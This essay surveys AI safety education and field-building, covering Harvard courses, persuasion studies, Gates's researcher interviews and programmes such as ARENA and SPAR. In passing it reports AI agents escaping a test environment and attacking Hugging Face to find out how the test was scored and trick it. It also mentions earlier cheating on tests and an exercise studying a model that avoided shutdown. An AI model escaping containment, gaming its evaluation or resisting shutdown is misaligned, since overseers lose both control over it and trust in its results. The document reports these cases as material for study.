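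The reputation has since improved. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) says that the question of extinction has moved from the margins into mainstream scientific and policy debate. University teaching has been slower to change, though there seems to be no count of alignment courses that would show by how much. Field took his machine learning concepts from Stanford course materials but his safety concepts from two literature reviews. This suggests that a student could learn the machine learning concepts in an ordinary degree but would probably have to seek out the safety concepts.

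Boaz Barak's Harvard course, CS 2881r, is an example of what a university can offer. *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, which he wrote partway through the semester, describes classes on alignment training methods, jailbreaks, the economic effects of AI, catastrophic risks and regulation. The course includes undergraduate and graduate students from science, engineering and law. Before each class they read the material and comment on it online, so he can see what confuses them. In one session they discussed the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, then wrote their own versions.

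At each lecture, a group of students also presents a small experiment. The first was on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Barak had worried that groups would not have time to achieve anything, but the results pleasantly surprised him. He thinks students learn a lot from experiments that fail, because researchers usually present only finished work.

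Some of Barak's difficulties could affect any new course, such as a group exercise that ran so long that he had to postpone the experiment. Others come from the subject itself. He found it hard to balance technical and philosophical material, and he fears that students learn less when lectures are too philosophical and they get too little hands-on practice. Weekly homework is hard to set for such a course, so he uses a small project and a final project instead. He also covers so many topics that he can't go far into any of them, and he says many deserve their own course.

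Few universities could easily copy the course. Barak works part time on OpenAI's alignment team, which gives him knowledge that most professors lack but also, as he acknowledges, a conflict of interest. He tries to include other perspectives, though he finds it easier to get speakers from OpenAI. The seven outside lecturers he had confirmed came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Even a well-connected Harvard professor got his guest lecturers from companies and nonprofits, so a department without such contacts may struggle to find anyone to teach the subject.

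The shortage of teachers may be easing, since most conference papers on safety now come from outside the safety organisations, and many of the people who write them presumably teach. But someone who studies one kind of attack on language models may not be ready to teach the range of topics in Barak's course. Textbooks can't quickly make up for the shortage either, because a chapter on topics this new would soon be out of date.

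### After the summer of 2026

All these surveys of knowledge predate the events that made AI risk front-page news. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, and that the argument had caught the attention of many non-experts. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's agreed.

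Almost all AI researchers and computer science students must have heard of the risk from AI by now. Awareness was probably not the main shortage even before now. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

News coverage teaches much less about alignment, as accounts of the Hugging Face attack show. The Los Angeles Times wrote that a swarm of 700 agents had hacked another company "to solve a problem". METR and Redwood Research investigated and, according to SmartMania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick it. This resembles the cheating that METR had found in earlier models,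 and it points to a problem that an alignment researcher could study. A reader of the newspaper account would learn that AI agents can be dangerous, but not that the attack was connected to how the test was scored.

Opinion among researchers may have shifted since the summer, but the evidence is poor. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey of 103 published AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Almost 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier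 development. The sample is small and the questions differ from those AI Impacts asked, so the figures cannot show a trend.

They also concern opinions and forecasts rather than knowledge. The change still matters to organisers of courses and student groups, because this audience would now learn little from a talk whose only message is that AI could be dangerous. Teaching people how alignment research works, and which of its claims are disputed, is as slow as it was before AI risk made headlines.

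## Do talks, courses and conversations change people's views?

An hour-long talk can change how people answer a survey that same evening. There is much less evidence that the change lasts, and almost none that it leads anyone into alignment research. Most of the studies are small, and organisers usually evaluated their own events or courses. Some course evaluations didn't ask about views on alignment.

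### A book talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares did the most detailed study of a single event, a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the threat of extinction from advanced AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

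About 180 people attended the talk. An anonymous online survey drew 129 answers beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The main question adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction, adding the assumption that AI companies went largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

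The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The mean is a better guide than the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. With only seven ranges, the median can only move from one midpoint to another, so a few changed answers can shift it by 20 points.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

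| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But only two experts moved down, which is too few to support an explanation. The other eight didn't change their answers, probably because they had heard most of the arguments before.

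The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because random changes would have moved about as many answers down as up. But without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments rather than the setting. People had just spent an hour with a speaker who believes the danger is extreme when they saw the same question again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt social pressure to give a higher figure, which anonymity reduces but can't remove.

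Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

One author was the speaker and the other was the moderator. Because the poll was anonymous, they had little chance to influence individual answers, but they chose the questions and interpreted the results. For example, they treat the rise in the audience's confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, among people who had little familiarity with the subject beforehand. But people may well feel surer after an hour of discussion built around one person's case without understanding the subject better, and the survey did not test understanding.

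The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, its average estimate was already about three times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which rose to 96% afterwards. Only 13 of the 89 were students, the same number as were retired, and eight were faculty or academic researchers. The study is therefore weak evidence about the people field-builders most want to reach.

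### How a gain can appear and then vanish

A survey taken as people leave a talk would give the same result whether they had changed their minds for good or only briefly. Suppose 100 people go to a talk, and their estimates of the risk average 50% beforehand. As they leave, 30 of them choose an answer 20 points higher than before and the other 70 repeat their first answer, so the average rises to 56%, close to the result at Harvard. Two months later, when the talk is no longer fresh in their minds, the 30 go back to their original answers and the average is 50% again.

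The way researchers count changes can also create an apparent effect. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* summarises ten surveys of 50 people each, who gave their views before and after seeing a media item about AI risk. On one measure, the researchers recorded an effect whenever a participant's estimate of the chance of extinction rose, and no effect when it stayed the same or fell. If 20 of the 50 people in a survey happened to answer a little higher the second time, 20 a little lower and 10 the same, the researchers would record an effect on 40% of them, even though the average might not have changed.

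The researchers' main result comes from a different measure, which concerned events that might cause human extinction. By that measure, 26% to 64% of participants became more aware of the risk, depending on the media item. The spread suggests that some items worked better than others, though with 50 people per survey, part of it will be noise. The percentages also overstate the effect unless the researchers subtracted the participants who became less aware.

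### Written arguments and counterarguments

AI Impacts tested written arguments about AI risk on the American public in what it calls a "casual little survey", reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. On average, people rated every argument, including one meant as a control, between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was. The arguments differed more in how they changed people's estimates of the risk. By that measure, the ones AI Impacts considered weakest, including the control, did roughly worst. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates most, and the argument that experts are worried, which campaigners use constantly, did worst of all.

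Arguments about AI risk seem to have had small effects. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports a sample of about 570 people and an average increase of 1.3%, presumably percentage points, when people saw only the arguments. The summary is machine-written, so its figures are less reliable. When people also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. The results also depended on whether people typed their answer, moved a slider or pressed a button.

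A reader of the AI Impacts post called it embarrassing that adding counterarguments could reverse the result, and proposed following each counterargument with a reply. At the Harvard event, Soares could similarly answer every objection Kestin raised, and the estimates rose. The two audiences were too different for a proper comparison. But if the direction of the change depends on who speaks last, many of these shifts are probably shallow, and a good article on the other side may reverse them.

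### What evaluations of courses measured

The available evaluations can't show whether courses change people's views more than talks do. One might expect them to, since a course has time to teach people how alignment research works.

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a graduate course at a private science and engineering university in Japan. It ran for three and a half hours every Wednesday for seven weeks. Students learned the basics of machine learning, then generative models, then alignment, including misspecified rewards. They did no programming. They worked in groups, and for the final project each group chose a risk from AI and planned how to test for it and reduce it.

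In 2024, 19 of the 35 enrolled students answered an anonymous survey at the end of the course. Sixteen were satisfied with the course, and 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved its aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety. Each result represents fewer than half of those enrolled. The survey didn't cover students' views on alignment before or after the course, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that the course caused any gain.

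One of the seven groups later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at the ICLR conference. This is better evidence of learning than the survey, because outside reviewers judged the work, but it covers only that group.

*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) describes a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder in spring 2024. The course included lectures, homework and a project on subjects such as fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions. Researchers asked students for their views at both the start and the end of the course. Students rated 28 statements about AI ethics and wrote short essays on three cases, including a system that sorts job applicants.

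*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* reports a sample of 66 students, but the abstract on the conference's page gives 56. The paper's breakdown supports the larger number, since the researchers invited 86 students, of whom 38 answered the first survey and 66 the second. The abstract describes a somewhat different analysis and was probably an earlier version. The 33 students who answered both surveys matter most for measuring change.

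The students' views did not change significantly on any of the four scales that Jayapal and colleagues built from the statements. One scale, concern for the ethical effects of AI, had little room to rise because students began at an average of 2.5 and the maximum was 3. Their essays did improve, with the average score for how deeply they discussed each issue rising from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3.

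That gain is small and could have several causes. The study had no comparison class, and a semester of graduate study might improve anyone's essays. The researchers also could not tell whether students had used AI to write them. One researcher graded every essay, and two colleagues checked a sample. They agreed with her only about half the time on how deeply students discussed fairness, so the team dropped that theme.

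Even a large change in these views would have revealed little about what students thought of alignment. The statements closest to the topic were about human control, such as the claim that people should have the last word over an AI system's decisions, and a student could agree with that without having heard of alignment.

The Colorado study is still useful because it measured both satisfaction and views in the same class. Students rated the ethics material 2.4 out of 3 for helpfulness, but their views stayed about the same. The Japanese students' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that their views changed. The essays also suggest that people can learn to discuss a subject better without changing their opinion of it, so a survey of opinions alone could miss much of what a course achieves.

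There seem to be no published before-and-after results on participants' views for introductory AI safety courses, only anecdotes. In *Thread: Reflections on the AGI Safety Fundamentals course?*, Clifford asked people who had taken one such course what they had gained. One participant became much more motivated to work on AI, but found it hard to separate the course's effect from that of recent events. Another valued the course but said that it "didn't change my mind much", because it spent so little time on whether AI is an existential risk. Many participants may have believed that it is before they enrolled, so a survey might show little change in their views however good the teaching was.

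The organisers of the Alignment Jams, weekend hackathons where newcomers try a small safety project, surveyed participants' attitudes before and after the first two events and offered to share the anonymised results privately. Without a comparison group, the results would have the same weakness as those from Harvard, but publishing them would at least show whether hackathons attract anyone who isn't already convinced.

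### Conversations with AI researchers

The best evidence on established researchers is now more than four years old. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. The sample is therefore much less self-selected than the audience for a book about extinction, although researchers could decline to take part.

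Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates also discussed the researchers' objections. Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied.

In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. If these are shares of the 82 interviewees who replied, they represent about 42 and 12 people. Even if the interview affected none of the 15 who did not reply, about 43% of all 97 interviewees would still have reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

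This is the longest follow-up of any study here, but Gates asked people whether the conversation had affected them, whereas the Harvard survey compared people's answers to the same question at two times. A researcher might truthfully say yes after learning a new term, or after becoming more sceptical. Some may also have said yes to be polite, since the person asking had interviewed them.

Gates also asked 58 of the researchers, at the time of the interview, whether they had changed their minds about anything. Twenty-four said yes, although Gates warns that the choice of whom to ask inflates the figure. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, and nobody who said no reported a new action at work. Gates concludes that the question is a useful test of how a conversation has gone. That seems reasonable as practical advice for interviewers, but the link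 between the two answers is weaker evidence of a real change, because someone inclined to give encouraging answers would probably do so both times.

Little else predicted which researchers would later report an effect. Neither their sympathy with the two arguments nor when they expected very capable AI to arrive made a clear difference. Field-builders would therefore have had little basis for picking out the most persuadable researchers in advance.

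### Which readings researchers liked

Field says Gates's interviews found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written by their peers, but this finding comes from a separate study. For that study, Gates and Collin Burns gave about 28 researchers eight introductions to AI safety, some of them essays and some talks (Gates, 2022, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*). They chose the researchers at random from authors at three leading conferences. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each item, and how informative they found it.

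An essay series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ranked first. Two of the most direct arguments that AI poses an existential risk, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, ranked last, although people in effective altruism think highly of both. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

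The general pattern is believable, but the exact ranking isn't. Everyone went through the items in the same order, so earlier items could influence the ratings of later ones, and the authors' names were visible. Gates's own talk was one of the eight items and came second. On the liking question, it scored 5.4 out of 7 and Steinhardt's series scored 5.7, a gap that one commenter calculated could easily be due to chance.

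The test also didn't measure whether the readings changed anyone's mind. A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* noted that some of the better-liked pieces were less insistent about existential risk, and worried that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to work on less relevant problems. Researchers may like a reading because it doesn't challenge them much. An essay that irritates most readers but leads one to take up alignment research could do more for the field than one that everybody enjoys.

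### From a changed opinion to a changed career

In Gates's follow-up, about 42 people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only about 12 had done anything new at work. Probably even fewer had begun alignment research, since the new action need not have been a research project. None of those who acted had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, though Gates did not ask everyone. Stated interest may therefore be a poor predictor of action.

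The interviews also suggest why so few acted. When Gates asked researchers whether they would work on alignment, they seemed to consider whether they had enough freedom to take on such a project and whether it was close enough to their existing research. An argument about extinction doesn't change either of these. Gates advises offering concrete alignment problems related to a researcher's existing work instead of general philosophical ideas. Students have more freedom to choose a subject, but they still need skills, a supervisor and an income.

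A researcher can also take up alignment without becoming more worried about AI, because a problem is interesting and fits their skills. A survey of opinions would miss that person. For a programme that aims to produce researchers, what participants do a year later matters more than their estimate of AI risk on the last day.

### What a better study would need

A fair test would randomly assign people to the talk or course, or to something else. Field did this on a small scale. He randomly gave each of the AI experts in his survey one of four readings, and asked them to rate nine statements about AI before and after. One reading was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk, so any change in its readers' ratings could not have come from an argument about extinction. *Just the Facts* (2026) makes a similar comparison in research on conspiracy beliefs. Some participants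 talk to an AI system about their conspiracy belief, and others talk to it about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs.

Field had 111 participants, or about 28 per reading, which is enough to detect only large effects. Ratings of whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on his five-point scale, so two groups' final ratings would have to differ by about 0.9 points for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more than half the gap between academics and safety researchers in his survey. Adjusting for the earlier ratings would make smaller effects detectable, but a brief passage would still have to be very persuasive to produce one. Participants also gave their second ratings straight after the reading, so the study could not show whether any change lasted.

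Researchers can check months later whether a change of view has lasted. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), conversations with an AI system reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Arguments about future AI may not have the same lasting effect, because people can't check a forecast of extinction against the facts as they can a claim about a past event. But Gates's 82 replies out of 86 suggest that AI researchers will answer a later survey from someone they have talked to, so the effect could be measured.

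The comparison group has to answer the later survey too. Suppose people who took a course in June 2026 were more worried about AI in October than in May. The attack on Hugging Face and the resignations that followed could explain the whole increase. If similar people who had not taken the course became just as worried, the course had no effect on participants' concern.

Popular courses could create a fair comparison group by awarding some of their places by lottery, since many already turn away applicants they would be happy to teach. They could then survey both the winners and the losers. The survey should test knowledge as well as ask about opinions, and the markers shouldn't know which group each person was in. It should also ask what people have done, such as starting a project or applying for a fellowship, and organisers should check some of those answers against public records. The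 analysis should include everyone who won a place, even those who dropped out, because the people who finish a course tend to be the keenest.

The number of participants a study needs depends heavily on what it measures. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of people who start a small alignment project would take about 140 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share who move into full-time alignment work would take more than 1,100 in each group. Few programmes teach that many people in a year, so several would have to assign people by the same lottery and ask them the same questions.

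## How do courses, student groups and bootcamps recruit newcomers?

Introductory alignment programmes range from a weekend hackathon to a five-week bootcamp. Most cost participants little but take a good deal of their time.

### Introductory courses

BlueDot Impact's courses grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its early alignment course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals and later AI Safety Fundamentals. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, 400 people joined its first AI safety course in 2022, and more than 10,000 have now taken one of its courses. That total includes courses on AI governance and biosecurity and doesn't show how many people finished.

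BlueDot Impact's current courses are free and online. Participants read for two to three hours before each session, then discuss the reading for two hours in a group of about eight with a facilitator. Most courses can be taken part-time, at about five hours a week for five weeks, or intensively, at about five hours a day for five days. BlueDot recommends starting with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course that covers the incentives behind AI development, its risks and ways to help, and is open to people of any background.

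BlueDot Impact's 30-hour technical course is for machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy professionals who need technical grounding. Applicants should know the basics of how developers train language models, and BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* directs those who don't to a two-hour introduction. A software engineer who took the course wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that it covered areas they had never seriously engaged with, such as threat models and ways of evaluating AI, and that the interpretability unit changed what they were working on. BlueDot hopes for this result, though this is only one participant's account.

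People who want to continue can take a 30-hour project course with weekly mentoring, or apply to BlueDot Impact for a grant to change careers. BlueDot's unit on understanding AI also lists optional exercises from ARENA, the bootcamp described below. In September 2026, BlueDot described a four-day experiment called Context Week, which aimed to help people understand the field and decide how to contribute.

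All the reading is available without the course, so the discussion has to be worth the extra time. In the thread that Clifford started about AGI Safety Fundamentals, one participant valued having a reason to do the reading and being corrected when they used a term wrongly. They also used the AI model Claude as a tutor, restating ideas and asking what was wrong, which helped even though Claude was too positive and missed some mistakes. They usually prepared for two to three hours per session and benefited more when they prepared more. Much of what a course adds may therefore come from reading that people would otherwise have put off.

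The thread also included complaints that some approaches in the readings seemed out of date, and one person wanted more counterarguments to the classic case for AI risk.

### Student groups

Student groups can reach people before they have chosen a career. They typically run a weekly reading course over a semester and invite speakers, and they are free to join. MIT AI Alignment and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team are two of the better-known groups. Adam Kaufman went from a Harvard reading group to a job at Redwood, which is the kind of path organisers hope for. Groups also give members regular contact with people on their campus who take the problem seriously, which reading and online courses cannot.

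The organisers of student groups have degrees to finish and then leave. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, tries to keep the groups going. It began by running SPAR, a research mentoring programme, and a programme that supported group organisers. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos announced that it would also take over Open Philanthropy's funding of organisers and combine everything in one scheme.

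Pathfinder looks for students who run groups on technical AI safety or AI policy. The application takes about an hour and includes recorded answers to two short questions. Successful applicants get funding and a mentor, who has usually organised a group for at least a year. Pathfinder asks mentors to be available for three weekly hour-long calls (*Apply as a Mentor*).

Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Each organiser may teach dozens of students or very few, so this figure can't be compared with BlueDot's. Kairos plans to fund regional organisers who would each serve several groups, and to start new groups at leading universities.

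### What ARENA teaches

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time bootcamp in London that lasts four or five weeks. It seeks people who care about AI safety, code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. The ninth round, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026, has about 30 places. ARENA pays for travel, visas, housing and meals but gives no stipend, so someone with a job must give up a month's pay or use their holiday.

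ARENA's eighth round, in May and June 2026, drew 571 applications, up from about 370 in the previous round. ARENA gives two different figures for the number of people it selected, 30 and 35, so it accepted about 5% or 6% of applicants. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished.

On most days participants hear a morning lecture and then work through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. An algorithm uses their daily feedback to pair them with people they work well with. The table lists the topics in order, with figures from the eighth round. Participants rated their own skill out of ten before and after the bootcamp, and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each topic alone.

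| Week | Topic | What participants do | Average self-rating, before and after | Estimated time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Neural networks | Build and train small networks | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| 1 | Transformers and interpretability | Build a language model, then study how its parts produce its behaviour | 3.7 to 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Train agents by reward, then train a language model on human feedback | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
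| 3 | Evaluations | Write tests for current models and build AI agents | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |
| 4 | Project | Replicate or extend a research result | – | – |

The third week of lessons covers reinforcement learning, the family of methods that gave ChatGPT its habit of mentioning goblins. Someone who has written such a training process should find it easier to see how a reward can go wrong.

### One exercise, step by step

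In one exercise from ARENA's interpretability week, participants work out how a language model continues a sequence that has already appeared once in its input. *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an independent study guide to ARENA's material by arena-in-12-weeks, explains the method.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Components called attention heads carry information forward from earlier positions. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones, and it takes the most information from wherever the weight is highest.

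Participants start by giving the model a block of random tokens twice in a row. The model can't have memorised a random block, so if its predictions improve during the repeat, it must be using the earlier copy. This test doesn't show how the model uses that copy.

The proposed explanation involves two heads in successive layers of the model. In the sequence A B C A B C, with positions numbered from 0 to 5, the head in the earlier layer marks each position with the token just before it, so position 1, which holds B, is marked "follows A". When the model reaches the repeated A at position 3, the head in the later layer, called an induction head, finds the position marked "follows A" and copies B from there into the prediction. The mechanism needs two layers because heads within a layer run at the same time, so they can't use each other's output.

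The explanation predicts exactly where an induction head should look. If the block has N tokens, then at position i in the repeat the head should put its weight on position i − (N − 1). In the example, that is 3 − 2 = 1. Participants write code to calculate an induction score for every head:

score = (1/N) × Σ A[i, i − (N − 1)], summed from i = N to i = 2N − 1

Here A[i, j] is the weight that the head gives to position j when the model is at position i. The score is the average weight on the predicted positions. A perfect induction head would score 1. With a block of 20 tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.03.

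The model in the exercise has two layers with 12 heads each. Two heads in the second layer usually score high, and one in the first layer clearly attends to the previous token, as the explanation requires. Participants then try other random blocks and lengths, and shuffle the second half to break the repetition. A real induction head should still score high on the repeated blocks but much lower on the shuffled ones.

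Even a high score shows only which tokens the attention head attends to. Participants still have to test whether the model depends on that head, and later exercises teach them to switch heads off and measure the effect. Participants who later study whether a model is hiding information will face the same difficulty, because it is easy to invent a plausible explanation of a model's internals. The exercise gives them practice in turning such an explanation into a numerical prediction that could be wrong.

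ARENA's newer exercises put more emphasis on failure. In one, added in 2026, participants work out why an attempt to steer a model by altering its internal activity failed. In another, they examine a model that took steps to avoid being shut down, and try to determine whether it was misaligned or there is a more ordinary explanation, such as the model being confused.

### What a bootcamp adds to free material

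ARENA publishes its exercises for free, so a determined reader could do all of them at home. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists five chapters, the largest of which covers interpretability and has 12 sets of exercises.

Participants in the eighth round of ARENA estimated that it would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn alone what ARENA taught them in four. They made these estimates at the end of a programme they had enjoyed, so the true saving may be smaller. The differences between topics are more informative, with estimated savings of more than two weeks on reinforcement learning but only a couple of days on evaluations. Some participants said that the evaluation exercises were less polished.

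The time saved on interpretability also seems to be shrinking. Participants in the sixth round thought they would have needed 3.5 weeks to learn it alone, those in the seventh 3.2 and those in the eighth 2.4. Better AI assistants might explain this, but so might differences between the people in each round. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, used to advise against using AI for the exercises. He now leans towards letting people use it to move faster, doing only the most worthwhile exercises themselves. He argues that ARENA's material still has advantages over working through a research paper with a coding assistant, because someone has tested the code, explained how each topic fits into the field and shown how the experiments can mislead.

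The self-ratings are weak evidence of skill. A significant minority of participants said afterwards that they had rated themselves too low at the start, which would inflate the gains in the table. Some participants also found the pace too fast and got through only about half of the interpretability material.

One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed. I find this more convincing than the estimates in weeks. It also fits participants' accounts of learning about the field from researchers over lunch in the building, an office shared by AI safety organisations and other training programmes. ARENA hopes participants will go on to a research fellowship or an engineering job in AI safety, and these conversations help them find out what is available.

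### Other bootcamps

ML4Good (2026) runs nine-day camps for about 20 people each, with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy. It scheduled four camps in Britain and France for September and October 2026, with about 80 places in total. Participants pay for their own travel, though some can get help. ML4Good seeks early-career researchers, engineers, policy professionals and generalists who have already taken a small step into the field, such as taking a BlueDot course.

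Redwood Research's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), where Max Nadeau worked as a teaching assistant, was a forerunner of both bootcamps. ARENA's early curriculum drew on MLAB's. In 2023 ARENA lasted six weeks and taught how to train models at scale, but it had no separate part on evaluations, which now take up a week. Bootcamps can change their syllabus this quickly because they don't need a university's approval.

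### First projects

Someone who can do the exercises still has to learn how to do research, which has no prepared answers. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) gives participants a first try at it by having them work on a mentor's project, remotely and part time, for three months. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects in AI safety, governance, security and biosecurity.

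Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants mentioned recent events such as the attack on Hugging Face. Kairos says that a larger share were weak, but that the number of strong applications also rose. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least one in twelve applicants.

A mentor gives newcomers an experienced person's judgement of their work, which they can't get from reading. Kairos hopes the projects will lead to publications and jobs, and some have.

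AI Safety Camp forms remote, part-time teams around research projects. Apart Research's hackathons take much less time, usually a weekend. That is too short for serious research, but participants can find out whether they enjoy it before committing their evenings to it for three months.

### Many people lightly or a few intensively

| Programme | Time for each participant | Recent intake | Costs to the participant |
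|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25–30 hours | More than 10,000 since 2022 | Free |
| ML4Good | 9 days | About 20 per camp | Travel |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, full time | 26 in mid-2026 | No stipend, but travel, housing and meals covered |
| SPAR | 3 months, part time | Well over 500 in the latest round | Remote, so no travel or housing |

None of these programmes appears to publish a current cost per participant, but BlueDot's fundraising allows a rough estimate. Its yearly figures suggest it had raised about $10 million by the end of 2024. By then it had trained between 3,500 and 4,800 people, depending on whether its participant counts are annual or cumulative. If it had spent all the money, the cost would have been $2,000 to $3,000 per person, and the true figure is probably lower.

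ARENA must cost more than that. It houses and feeds people in London for up to five weeks, and the eighth round had six organisers and teaching assistants for 26 participants, although some assistants worked on rotation.

SPAR needs few staff of its own, but it still takes skilled people's time, mostly from mentors who work elsewhere. Kairos, which runs SPAR, had only three staff in January 2026, just after a round with 309 participants on 80 projects. Each project had about four participants, close to ARENA's ratio of participants to staff. Kairos now plans to hire research managers to help less experienced mentors, and to put less effort into keeping costs such as computing low, so SPAR will probably become more expensive.

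Organisers can compare breadth and depth by counting participants' hours. At 40 hours a week, ARENA's 26 participants spent about 5,200 hours there, enough for 208 people to take a 25-hour course. The course is the better use of those hours if the organisers don't yet know who is suited to the work, since most of the 208 can find out within a few evenings that they aren't. The course won't teach technical skills such as finding an induction head, but it may be enough for a civil servant or an engineer who plans to stay in the same job and needs to understand the risks.

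The programmes also depend on one another, which makes their costs hard to compare. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme, so another course or group has often paid to find its participants and introduce them to the field. BlueDot can do less for its keenest participants if the next programme has no places for them.

### The people these routes miss

Mid-career professionals can fit an introductory course around a job, but a bootcamp such as ARENA means five weeks away without pay, which is easier for a doctoral student than for a parent with a mortgage. Seven of the 29 participants in ARENA's seventh round were software engineers. In the eighth, only one of 26 was, and most of the others came from universities or AI safety. Both groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance.

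The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a 14-week part-time programme designed for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for months, as described in TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*. Kairos also plans workshops for people in mid-career. It says short workshops are the best method it knows for getting people who have already heard of AI safety to move into the field full time, though this is its judgement of its own programme.

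Online programmes serve people outside the United States and Britain better than in-person ones do. BlueDot runs groups across time zones, and SPAR's autumn 2025 participants came from 55 countries. ARENA pays for flights and visas, and its eighth round included people from India and Argentina, but everyone has to come to London. Its lists of countries for its two 2026 rounds don't include China, although Tsinghua University publishes more English-language safety papers than almost any other institution. ML4Good teaches its camps in English, and in mid-2026 was still hoping to add one in East Asia.

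Non-researchers have fewer places to go once they finish an introductory course. BlueDot, ML4Good and SPAR all have options for people interested in policy, but ARENA requires Python, and there is no equivalent bootcamp for people who want to run an organisation. Student group leaders already have relevant experience in recruiting, teaching and organising, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that most of them want to become researchers, partly because they tend to study computer science and technical jobs pay better.

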